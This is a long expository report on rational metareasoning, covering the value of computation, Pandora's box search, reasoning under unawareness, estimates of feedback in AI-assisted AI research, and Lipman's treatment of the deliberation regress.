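They regarded a third result as their most significant. Choosing the best sequence of tests is PSPACE-hard when the result of one test can determine which to run next, and most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For example, suppose a robot reaches a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and must be certain which it is before moving on. It can check whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object makes a sound, and whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors,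 but if it has time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test.

These worst-case results show that an agent can't always follow the policy that decision theory recommends. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that thinking harder about what to think about only moves the burden up another level. But the results don't imply that every decision about what to think about is hard, or that a nearly optimal plan is out of reach. Conitzer and Sandholm say they didn't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning.

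### Learning what is worth thinking about

If calculating the exact value of a computation takes too long, an agent might learn to estimate it. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that relies on two quantities that are easier to calculate. One is the benefit of performing a computation and then acting immediately, and the other is the benefit of learning everything relevant at once. If more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the computation's true benefit lies between the two.

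The method estimates the benefit as a weighted average of these two quantities and a third, the benefit of learning everything about only the part of the problem the computation concerns. It then subtracts an estimate of the cost of thinking. It sets the weights by trying different values in thousands of simulated decisions and keeping those that perform best.

In the example with two unknown parts, this method can follow the best plan exactly without comparing any plans. At the start, making a single check and then acting has no benefit, but knowing B completely would be worth 1. Averaging these two values puts the benefit of the first check at 0.5, which is more than its cost of 0.2, so the agent makes the check. If the first part turns out to be worth 0, both values fall to zero and the agent stops.

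Callaway and colleagues tested the method on a choice among two to five options with unknown success rates. The agent could simulate an option up to 24 times before choosing. Each simulation reduced its score by an amount that varied between tests. The scores below are average rewards after these deductions.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Plan ahead about one option at a time | 0.656 |
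| Learned estimate | 0.654 |
| Look one step ahead | 0.60 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 |
| Always think as long as possible | 0.20 |

The learned estimate reached 99.1 percent of the best possible score. A policy from Hay and colleagues, which plans any number of computations but considers only one option at a time, did slightly better. On small planning problems, where the agent had to choose a sequence of moves, the learned estimate reached 98.4 percent. Callaway and colleagues didn't calculate the best policy for larger problems, because it would have taken well over six hours, so they could show only that the learned estimate did better there than the other approximations.

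They then tested whether the method was worth the time it took. In a simulated emergency, an official had 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty was 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that was seriously damaged. Each city started with a 10 percent chance of serious damage, so evacuating was better than staying, which had an expected penalty of 2. One weather simulation that showed no serious damage would lower the chance to 5 percent and make the two choices equal, and it would take a second to make staying better. An official who looked only one simulation ahead would therefore see no reason to run any.

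Using the learned estimate to choose the next simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when Callaway and colleagues counted several seconds for every choice, all the choices together took the time of at most one simulation, and the official made better decisions than one who divided the simulations equally among the cities. But they didn't count the time it took to learn the weights. They also gave the method an exact model of how each computation would change the agent's beliefs, which a real agent might not have.

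People also seem to solve the problem partly by learning. Callaway and colleagues cite psychological research, including *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* by Lieder and Griffiths (2017), as evidence that people learn from experience which ways of thinking work in which situations. On this account, people predict the value of each mental operation from features of the task and their current beliefs. In at least some cases, they seem to do this by repeating what has worked before. This would explain how people can choose what to think about without an elaborate calculation, but a habit may not suit an unfamiliar problem.

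### Thinking while learning about the world

In most of these models, the agent knows how the world works but hasn't yet calculated what follows from it. The agent in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) instead has to learn about its environment by acting in it, and before each action it decides how far ahead to plan.

They studied an agent playing two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each play may bring a reward and gives the agent evidence about the machine. A computation extends the agent's plan by one more possible play and its consequences, at a fixed cost and without adding new evidence. The agent assumes that after the plan ends, it will stay with whichever machine looks best and learn nothing more. For example, if it estimates one machine's chance at 60 percent and the other's at less, and 10 plays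 remain, it values those plays at 6 payouts.

Without planning, the agent plays the machine that looks best. Planning can show that it would do better to try the other machine, because what the agent learns might improve many later plays. Godara and Alemán proved that, under the best policy, the agent plans only when planning could change its next action. If further planning would affect only later actions, the agent can wait, since most of the situations it might plan for will never arise. They also proved that further planning never lowers the agent's estimate of either machine, so the agent should stop planning and play once one machine looks at least as good as the other could turn out to be.

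These results ruled out many plans, but Godara and Alemán still had to approximate the best policy, and their main tests covered only short games. As the penalty for computation increased, their simulated agents explored uncertain machines less and repeated their choices more. Experiments have found the same two changes in people under time pressure or with other demands on their memory. This agreement is encouraging, but it extends only to the direction of the changes, not their size.

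The model is better at explaining how a well-adapted agent would behave than how an agent could work this out for itself. The test for when to stop planning uses the true value of the other machine under perfect play, which the agent could find only by solving the whole game. Godara and Alemán acknowledge that research on metareasoning usually takes the outside standpoint, describing the best solution and leaving aside how evolution, development or the agent itself might find it.

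### Language models that decide how much to reason

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering face this problem with every question, because longer reasoning takes more time and computing power. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to these models. The model should take the most valuable reasoning step available, and answer when no step is valuable enough to justify the time and computing power it would take.

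Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and each additional paragraph of reasoning subtracts 0.03. A paragraph that would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 70 percent has a net value of 0.07. If the chance is already 98 percent, no paragraph is worthwhile, since even certainty would add only 0.02. To decide this way, a model needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right and of how much more reasoning would help. It would stop too soon if it were overconfident, and continue too long if it overestimated the benefit of further reasoning.

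*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefits and downsides to the design of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent can reason, use a tool, gather evidence or verify a result, and each of these delays the end of the task. Some also change things outside the agent, as when a tool returns information and clicks a button in the same step. In the earlier examples, checking B didn't change what A and B were worth. When a check can change the options, the agent has to weigh that change, along with the delay, against the check's benefit.

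### One decision or many

Most of the thinking described so far serves a single decision. The agent checks B, chooses, and has no further use for what it learned. Self-improvement is supposed to help with many later decisions, so its value depends on how many there will be.

Suppose the agent in the opening example can build a tool that reduces the cost of checking B from 2 to 0.5. The tool costs 30 and saves 1.5 per decision, so it is worth building only if the agent expects to face the same choice more than 20 times. It would also make other checks worthwhile if they improve a decision by more than 0.5 but less than 2.

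Callaway and colleagues' method is itself an improvement of this sort. After training on 10,000 simulated decisions, it scored about 0.05 points more per decision than looking one step ahead in the test with up to five options. If we subtract a thousandth of a point for each simulated decision, training takes away 10 points, which the agent would recover after roughly 190 real decisions. For this reason, Callaway and colleagues recommend the method mainly for problems an agent will face repeatedly.

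Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observed that earlier writers on the cost of reasoning, including Good, seemed to be looking for the right deliberation for each decision. This approach identifies the best program for a machine only if the program will make a single decision in a single situation. If it will make many decisions, a fast program that reasons imperfectly about each one may be better.

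In the running example, the 20 hours spent studying p inform one decision, whether to search. The 100-hour search could speed up 900 hours of later work. The value of computation can apply to both if the agent counts the benefit to every later task, but p has to come from outside the theory.

### How the approach meets the five conditions

An agent can apply the value of computation before it acts, because the calculation uses expected rather than actual results. Once the agent's beliefs are fixed, the rule also excludes many choices. For example, it forbids the 20-hour study if the agent believes p is either 0.05 or 0.15, but requires it if the agent believes p is either 0.02 or 0.18. As with the 1/9 threshold, the rule constrains the agent only if those beliefs come from a source independent of the choice, such as records of similar searches.

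The rule only partly meets the condition about cost, because it counts the effort of each computation but not the effort of working out what that computation is worth. This omission hardly matters in the tornado example, where choosing a simulation takes milliseconds and running one takes at least 15 minutes. It matters much more when the thinking being evaluated is itself quick, as with the habits that worried nostalgebraist.

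The remaining two conditions, that a standard should fit inside the agent and rest on more than past success, are difficult to meet together. The exact value of computation has a clear justification, because it follows from the same principles as any other choice under uncertainty. But Conitzer and Sandholm's results suggest that in many problems no agent could calculate the best policy in time. The approximations do fit inside the agent, but they are justified mostly by good test results, and sometimes the threshold for when to stop thinking is also chosen by testing. Hay and colleagues built a program to play Go on a small board, which won up to 64 percent of its games against a similar program with a standard search method. They chose the value below which it would stop thinking by trying several and seeing which won most often.

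Callaway and colleagues tested their policies on thousands of new simulated decisions and could often compare the results with the best possible score, which is better evidence than one lucky success. An agent has good reason to rely on such a policy if its own decisions resemble the simulated ones. But the simulations specified everything each computation might reveal and how likely each result was, and an agent looking for a method that nobody has thought of yet doesn't have that information.

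## Betting on discoveries that cannot be described in advance

An agent that can list every possible result of a search, with the odds of each, can use a simple rule to decide what to try first and when to stop. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes. She knows the cost of opening each box and the odds of each possible value of the prize inside. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found. The boxes might be rival technologies for making the same product, where a firm could develop several but would use only one.

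Weitzman showed that Pandora needs just one number for each box, its *reservation price* z. This is the prize she would need to have in hand already for opening the box to be no better and no worse than stopping. If she learns the contents immediately, z solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)],

where c is the cost of opening the box, X is the unknown prize, and E takes the average over its possible values. She opens the box with the highest z first and stops once her best prize exceeds the z of every box still closed.

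Suppose one box costs 10 to open and has a 20 percent chance of containing 100. Otherwise it is empty. If Pandora already held a prize of 50, opening this box would gain her another 50 a fifth of the time. That is 10 on average, which equals the cost, so z is 50. A second box costs 5 and has an even chance of containing 40 or nothing, which gives a z of 30. If only one box were available, the first would be worth 10 on average and the second 15. But with both available, Pandora should open the riskier box first, because she then ends up with 22 on average, compared with 21 if she starts with the safer one.

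If she opens the safer box first, she will open the riskier one whatever she finds, because even a prize of 40 is below 50, so she always pays both costs. If she opens the riskier box first, she finds 100 a fifth of the time and can stop, which saves her 5. The average saving is 1, and this is the only difference between the two orders. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar example in the same way.

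In Weitzman's example, a research department is considering two technologies. The first costs less to develop, takes less time, saves more on average and has a less variable payoff. Developed alone, the first is worth 55.5 and the second 19.7. Yet the department should start with the second, because it has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, far more than the first could. After allowing for delay and interest, the reservation price is about 56 for the first and 58 for the second. The advantage is small, since starting with the second is worth 56.3 and starting with the first is worth 55.9.

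A box's reservation price depends only on its cost, its delay and its chance of containing something better than z. It doesn't matter how bad the other results are, because Pandora can ignore a poor prize and open another box. Weitzman concluded that searchers should investigate unlikely but very valuable possibilities early. This advice assumes that they can try something else afterward. If Pandora could open only one of the two boxes in the first example, she should choose the safer one.

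### Where self-improvement departs from the boxes

Weitzman's rule scores each box separately. Hay and colleagues showed that scoring options this way can go wrong when an agent is choosing computations. The rule works in Pandora's problem because of several assumptions that often fail for self-improvement.

One difference is that Pandora keeps only one prize, while an agent that finds a faster algorithm and a better way of storing data can usually use both. If Pandora could keep both prizes, the order in which she opened the boxes wouldn't matter, and the two boxes would be worth 25 together.

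Weitzman's model also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. He thought that when prizes are related, it is probably better to start with a box that reveals something about the rest, but he doubted that a simple rule could capture this. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) later showed that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn during the search.

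Pandora also has to open a box before she can take its contents, but an agent can adopt a new method without testing it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that the option to take an unopened box can change both the best order in which to open boxes and the best time to stop.

The agent with 1,000 hours may also run out of time before it has tried everything worth trying. Weitzman's rule doesn't specify which boxes Pandora should open if she can open only some of them.

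His list of omissions also includes opportunities that appear during the search. Pandora can see all her boxes from the start and knows the odds for each, but an agent looking for a method nobody has thought of can't list the boxes.

### Valuing a result the agent can't describe

Economists distinguish uncertainty from *unawareness*. A doctor who wonders whether a patient has pneumonia or bronchitis is uncertain, while a doctor in 1700 who had never conceived of a virus was unaware of one possible cause of the illness. An ordinary expected-value calculation can't include a result that the agent can't name, but an agent that has often been surprised has good reason to expect more surprises.

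Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, allowed for such results by adding "none of the above" to the agent's list of possibilities. This entry may stand for one unknown result, many or none. In their example, a patient can take either of two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have an unforeseen side effect. Of the nine possible combinations of results, the patient can fully describe only four. Under their theory, the patient gives the unknown result a probability and a utility, which represents excitement about the unknown if it is high and fear if it is low.

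Suppose the agent with 1,000 hours thinks its 100-hour search has a 5 percent chance of finding a method that halves the time per task, an 8 percent chance of finding something it can't describe, and an 87 percent chance of finding nothing. Let V be the total number of tasks it expects to complete if it finds the unknown thing. With the search, its expected total is

0.87 × 900 + 0.05 × 1,800 + 0.08V = 873 + 0.08V.

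This is more than 1,000 only if V is above about 1,588. An agent that sets V at 2,000 will search, and one that sets it at 1,000 will start work immediately. Both follow the theory, which specifies how to use V in the calculation and requires an agent's choices to be consistent with each other, but leaves the agent to choose V.

Karni and Vierø dealt with unknown results of known actions and left the discovery of new actions for later work. This gap matters particularly for self-improvement, because a faster method is a new action. The agent can partly avoid the problem by treating the search as the action and the new method as its result, as in the calculation above. But V then has to sum up everything the agent would later do with a method it can't yet imagine. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the framework to decisions over long periods, during which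 an agent may become aware of new possibilities many times.

An agent also has to revise its beliefs after a discovery. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that it should keep the relative odds of the possibilities it already knew about. Suppose an agent gives a search a 10 percent chance of success and a 90 percent chance of failure. It then learns of a third possibility, a faster method that spoils some of the tasks. If it gives this a 20 percent chance, it should divide the remaining 80 percent in the old proportion, with 8 percent for success and 72 percent for failure. The rule does not specify how much probability the new possibility should get.

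The rule also seems too strict for some discoveries. If the flawed method reveals a previously unnoticed structure in the tasks, the agent might reasonably think that a method without the flaw has become more likely relative to failure.

A discovery can also raise or lower the number of further surprises the agent should expect, and Karni and Vierø's later theory allows for both. As explorers mapped the Earth, they left fewer unknown regions to find, while the discovery of the structure of DNA showed biologists how much more there was to learn. An agent needs evidence from outside the theory to decide which kind of discovery it has made.

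### Forecasting novelty from a record

One source of evidence is the agent's record of earlier attempts. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses such a record to forecast whether the next result will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ N₁/N.

N is the number of attempts so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds of result that have appeared exactly once. If four kinds have appeared exactly once in 50 attempts, the next result has about an 8 percent chance of being a new kind. The 8 percent in the previous calculation could have come from a record like this.

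The estimate works because each of the 50 attempts can be treated as if it came after the other 49. Four of them would then have produced something new, because their results appeared only once. If the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, it should have roughly the same chance of producing something new, and the agent can estimate that chance without any idea of what the new result might be.

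But the next attempt may not resemble the earlier ones. An agent that tries its most promising ideas first will use up the easy discoveries, so the estimate will be too high. If it moves to an unexplored field or builds a better instrument, the estimate may be too low. Fifty attempts to adjust one algorithm's settings are weak evidence of what would happen if the agent replaced the algorithm.

The estimate also depends on how the agent sorts its results. If it counts every small difference as a new kind, all 50 results are unique and the estimate is 100 percent. If it uses only two kinds, "faster" and "not faster", the estimate falls to zero once each has appeared twice. An agent that chose its categories after seeing the results could produce almost any estimate. Even with sensible categories, chance has a large effect when there are only 50 results. The number of kinds seen only once could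 easily have been two or seven instead of four, which would put the estimate at 4 or 14 percent.

For an agent seeking a particular kind of success it has never had, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, refers to Laplace's rule of succession. If the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely, then after n failures the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After 50 failures, this is about 2 percent, but the chance of at least one success in the next 50 attempts is about 50 percent. Yudkowsky uses the rule to argue that the next advance in AI probably won't start a runaway process of self-improvement, though the chance that some later advance will is much higher. The rule assumes near-total ignorance, so an agent that knows anything about why its attempts failed should be able to make a better estimate.

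### Why the chance of novelty isn't its value

The Good–Turing estimate counts every new result equally, however useful it is. Suppose that 99 of every 100 new results would leave the agent's speed unchanged and the other would make it a hundred times faster. On average, a new result would then nearly double the agent's speed. With 900 hours left, V would be about 1,791, enough to justify the search in the earlier calculation. Without the exceptional result, V would be 900, and the agent should start work. A record of 50 attempts would have only about a 4 percent chance of containing such a result, so the agent would almost certainly have to decide whether to search without having seen the kind of result that would justify it.

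Yudkowsky argues that unknown results are likely to be worth more than a random sample would suggest, because a capable agent looks for useful possibilities and passes over bad ones. Such an agent benefits from a wide range of unknown results, just as Pandora benefits from variety because she can ignore a poor prize. The argument holds only if the agent can recognize a bad result and decline it. The first victims of HIV, which Karni and Vierø give as an example of a discovery nobody could have imagined, had no chance to decline it.

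Yudkowsky also saw a danger in this argument, because people can always appeal to unknown benefits, whether or not any exist. He wasn't sure how people in a world without such benefits could find that out. An agent that sets V based on what it might be missing could justify any search.

### Extrapolating from past returns

An agent that can't estimate what an individual discovery will be worth might instead assume that its next investment will return about as much as its earlier ones did. Yudkowsky's paper concerns one kind of return, the further improvement an agent gets when it uses the gains from one improvement to look for the next. He calls this returns on cognitive reinvestment.

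He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each early step, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Fermi understood the physics and correctly predicted that after the next step the level would keep climbing, whereas someone who knew only the earlier results would have expected it to level off again.

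At that point, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An observer could not have predicted that difference from the earlier readings.

Nobody understands self-improvement as well as Fermi understood neutrons. Yudkowsky found that historical returns on investment don't follow one pattern. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength, but better algorithms later let Deep Rybka 3 reach a rating about 500 points above Deep Blue's with about a fifth of the computing power. Scientists publish exponentially more papers, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that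 researchers should model what causes returns in each case instead of looking for a single law.

The economist Robin Hanson preferred to rely on past trends. Psychologists call this the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar ones. Experiments support this approach, finding that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine the details of this year's plans.

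Yudkowsky replied with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned that an observed pattern may break down when the policy behind it changes. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months while human researchers design them. If the researchers then ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that nine, and then four and a half, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe this forecast, but he thought progress should speed up if researchers could make themselves faster.

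His objection is particularly serious for an agent studying its own record, because self-improvement changes the agent that produced the record. But a causal model can also be wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own made only vague predictions. He suggested that the outside view becomes less reliable when a new case differs from the old cases more than they differ from one another. By that test, an agent that has made 20 small changes to a program can learn a good deal from them about the next small change, but much less about the effects of redesigning how it chooses changes.

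### Measuring the feedback in AI research

AI companies now use their systems to help develop better ones, which makes it possible to estimate something like k from data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. In their model, research raises algorithmic efficiency, so that training a system of given ability takes less computing power. Greater efficiency leads to more capable systems, and these add to the research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if

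r × e × s > 1.

Here, r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort, e is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and s is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If the product of the three is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one.

Cunningham and colleagues took r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. On this scale s is about 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index adds more than about 15 percent to research effort.

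Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. When Sonnet appeared, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. If all of that increase came with the 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, which is below the threshold of 15 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

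Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for e, the factor they were comparing with the threshold. They think the reported fourfold gain is probably too high. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research needs computing power for experiments. But they believe e has been increasing, so an average over 16 points may understate its current value.

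The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, although it uses the threefold figure. If research effort still tripled each year, the tenfold figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below the estimate of 9 percent. In a note that the research organization METR published and describes as a first draft (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

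Even a correct estimate might not hold for long. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches quickly but be unable to reach the high ones.

Returns can also fall because part of the work stays slow. Suppose each of the running example's one-hour tasks consists of 30 minutes of calculation and 30 minutes of checking, and each discovery halves only the calculation time. The first discovery reduces the task to 45 minutes, the second to 37.5 and the third to just under 34, but further discoveries of this kind can never bring it below the 30 minutes spent checking. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration that can precede such a slowdown a growth spurt.

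They also consider that AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. In this report's terms, the agent's self-improvement would speed up while its direct work hardly benefited.

An agent can't decide how to divide its hours between searching and working just by knowing whether its improvement is accelerating. Suppose it has 1,000 hours, and each 100-hour search is certain to succeed but adds half as much speed as the one before, taking the agent from one task an hour to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75. Despite these diminishing returns, it should search twice, because it completes 1,800 tasks after one search, 2,000 after two and 1,925 after three. If every search instead doubled its speed, it should stop after eight or nine, either of which yields 51,200 tasks. A tenth search would double its speed again but leave no time for tasks.

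## Deciding how long to deliberate about deciding

Suppose a person can win $10 by naming the millionth digit of π. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth $1, and computing the digit can add at most $9. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage used a bet like this to point out a difficulty in expected utility theory, which requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. The definition of π determines all its digits, so the theory requires the person to work out the right one before betting, even if the work costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox". *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) starts from this question.

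The difficulty remains even if the computation has a price. The person should compute the digit only if this costs less than $9, but they may not know what it will cost, and deciding how long to look for a fast method would take time too, which brings back the regress problem. Mongin (2000) writes in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that the economist Sidney Winter was the first to raise this problem in a discussion of bounded rationality, in 1975. In daily life people stop after a few steps, and Lin (2014) describes the problem as how to explain what would make stopping rational.

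### The most that deliberation can be worth

One answer uses the limit from Hay and colleagues that thinking about a decision can't be worth more than knowing everything relevant to it. Suppose the agent with 1,000 hours thinks that p, the chance that its 100-hour search will succeed, is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.30. The average, 0.16, is above the 1/9 threshold, so without further thought the agent should search and can expect to complete 1,044 tasks. If it knew p, it would search only when p was 0.30. It would then complete 1,000 tasks half the time and expect 1,170 the other half, or 1,085 on average. Knowing p is therefore worth 41 tasks, which is the most that thinking about p can be worth.

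A test that reveals p also takes time. Each hour of testing costs the agent 1 task if it then starts work and 1.3 if it then searches, so a perfect test that takes h hours leaves it with an expected total of

1,085 − 1.15h.

This falls to 1,044 when h is about 36. A perfect test that takes longer isn't worth running, and an unreliable one has to be even shorter to be worthwhile.

The limit applies to all levels of deliberation together. The agent might spend some hours testing, some choosing the test, and some deciding how to choose it, but for each of those hours it completes at least one fewer task. It can therefore reject any plan for thinking about p that it expects to take more than 41 hours, without examining the levels one by one.

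This example also has a looser limit that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about p. The agent can always find out whether the search will succeed by searching. If the search can waste at most 100 hours, then knowing the result in advance can't be worth more than the 100 tasks the agent could have completed in that time, even if a successful search would make the agent a thousand times faster.

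### Choosing a test and running it

Within these limits, the agent still has to divide its time between levels. Suppose the first test it thinks of would take 30 hours. Running it would leave an expected total of 1,050.5 tasks, only 6.5 more than searching at once. But if the agent first spends m hours comparing tests, it will find one that takes only 30/(1 + m) hours. All its deliberation then takes

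m + 30/(1 + m)

hours, which is least when m is about 4.5. The agent spends 4.5 hours choosing a test and 5.5 running it, and it can expect to complete about 1,074 tasks.

It might do even better by first working out how to compare tests. But this could save only some of the 10 hours it now plans to spend, so even a perfect method that took no time would add only about 11 more tasks, whereas thinking about p could add up to 41. If each new level of deliberation saves most of the time that the level below would have taken, there will soon be too little left to save. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) similarly thinks that in real deliberation, the effort of solving each higher-level problem increases rapidly while the benefits soon diminish.

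This gives the agent a reason to expect a short climb. But the agent also needs to know how much an hour of comparing tests will shorten the test, and it may know no more about that than it did about p.

### When the tests keep failing

The 41-task limit protects the agent only if it has good reason to trust its forecasts. Suppose it runs a test that it expects to reveal p in 10 hours, and the test reveals nothing. The agent now has 990 hours. It can expect to complete about 1,032 tasks if it searches at once, and could expect about 1,073 if it already knew p, so knowing p is still worth 41 tasks. If it is as confident in another 10-hour test as it was in the first, it should run that one too.

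An agent that always expects the next test to work repeats this calculation many times. If every test fails, it runs 49 before another no longer seems worthwhile. It then has 510 hours left and completes 510 tasks, about half as many as it could have expected from searching at the start. Each test looked like a good investment when the agent began it, much as each new level did to the agent in nostalgebraist's parable.

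An agent with accurate probabilities would very rarely have such a long run of failed tests, as in Hay and colleagues' example of repeated simulations. A sensible agent would also lose confidence in its tests as the failures accumulated. How fast it should do so depends on the probability it gave, before the first test, to none of them working, and it may never have checked that estimate.

The agent could instead set a limit at hour zero, say 36 hours, and act when the time runs out. This would prevent the worst losses. But if the agent still believes at hour 36 that one more 10-hour test will reveal p, its calculation will favor continuing. To keep to the limit, it needs a reason to trust the limit more than the calculation. In nostalgebraist's terms, at least one of the two, the limit or the calculation, remains in the boundary.

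### Lipman's fixed point

Economists had begun to explain imperfect choices by assuming that finding the best action takes effort and that people therefore choose the best decision procedure, given the effort it requires. The regress was also a problem for this approach, because finding the best procedure should take effort too. Lipman asked whether an economist could, without contradiction, assume that people choose the best procedure.

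Lipman imagines a person with two options. One pays $100. The other pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. The person can read the number, and mathematics settles whether it is prime, but the person may not know the answer. Lipman treats this like any other uncertainty. The person considers both answers possible, although one is mathematically impossible, and rules that one out by thinking. According to Lipman, the philosopher Ian Hacking was the first to discuss this approach, in a reply to Savage.

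Lipman begins with the person's uncertainty about which of the two options pays more. He then adds every way the person could reduce that uncertainty, such as testing the number on a calculator or finding a quicker approximation. A complete procedure specifies which computation to perform first and what to do after each possible result. The person may be uncertain about these procedures too, and may not know, for example, how long the test will take or whether the calculator can handle a number of that size. So Lipman adds this uncertainty to the model, along with ways to reduce it, such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a programming language. The person may be uncertain about those as well, so Lipman repeats the process.

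Let O be a set of options, U(O) the person's uncertainty about them, and D(U(O)) the set of procedures for choosing under that uncertainty, including the option of simply acting. The process ends if it reaches a set for which

O = D(U(O)).

Such a set is a *fixed point*. It already contains every way the person could improve their choice among its options, so another round would add nothing.

Lipman found that even infinitely many rounds may not be enough. For example, a procedure could start with a computation from round 1, continue with one from round 2, then one from round 3, and so on without end. No numbered round contains this procedure, because each contains only procedures that use computations from earlier rounds. Lipman therefore gathered the results of all the numbered rounds into a new set and started adding to that. He repeated this process to form a transfinite sequence, which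 continues beyond the infinitely many numbered rounds, and proved that it eventually reaches a fixed point.

The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of their uncertainty the person can learn about from one computation. Without it, there would always be more possible computations than the person's uncertainty could cover, and the process could never end. The ordinary infinite sequence of rounds is enough under stronger limits, where procedures have a maximum number of steps, each computation has only finitely many possible results, and each concerns only finitely many aspects of the person's uncertainty. An agent with 1,000 hours meets the first condition if every computation takes it some minimum time.

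Lipman stresses that the economist, not the person, goes through this sequence to arrive at a complete description of the person's options. Once the description includes every way of thinking further, the economist can assume without contradiction that the person chooses whichever option seems best to them. Thorstad objects that as the sequence grows longer, it becomes harder to believe that the problem it describes has much to do with the one the person faces. The proof also shows only that a complete description exists, not how to construct it.

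### How little "choose what seems best" rules out

Lipman's assumption gives an agent very little guidance. Suppose one person facing the 500-digit number thinks it has a 60 percent chance of being prime. The uncertain option is then worth $80 to them, so they take the $100. Another person knows that only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime. If they have no reason to think that someone chose this number specially, the uncertain option is worth almost $200 to them, so they take it. Both satisfy the assumption because they choose what seems best to them. The assumption excludes only someone who thinks one option is better but takes the other, and Lipman doubts that anyone could predict behavior based purely on whim.

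Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses the distinction between thin and broad theories of rationality. A thin theory covers whether people choose well given their preferences and options, while a broad theory also covers whether their beliefs and preferences are rational. Lipman's assumption is a thin standard. The agent that runs 49 failed tests satisfies it at every step, because another test always seems best. So does the agent in the parable, as long as it expects each new level to be worthwhile.

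Lipman takes the person's beliefs as given, and he says that explaining how people form them is an important and difficult problem. People who don't see all the implications of what they know can be influenced by how a problem is presented. Lipman imagines a person choosing from a table of 45,000 strategies, where the strategy in the second row is always better than the one in the first. The person will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy is moved to the 20,000th row, they are more likely to miss it, even though the payoffs are the same.

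He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so the agent can never eliminate all its uncertainty. Adding more levels to the description therefore doesn't remove nostalgebraist's boundary. The agent will have to use whatever procedure it settles on while still unsure how good that procedure is.

None of this is a flaw in Lipman's proof, which he wrote for economists who wanted to know whether they could describe a person of limited rationality as making the best choice. He showed that they could. But nostalgebraist wants to know which choice the person should make.

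### A regress that doesn't settle

Lipman's result concerns whether a list of options can be complete. Mongin shows that the agent can keep changing its mind as it takes into account more and more of the resources it uses.

Mongin first argues that some infinite regresses are harmless. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle criticized theories on which an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. The planning would then need intelligent planning of its own, and so on forever, which Ryle considered absurd. But game theorists often make an assumption with infinitely many levels: every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on. They can define this assumption without listing every level. For decisions, Mongin proposes that a regress is harmless if, from some level upward, every level gives the same recommendation.

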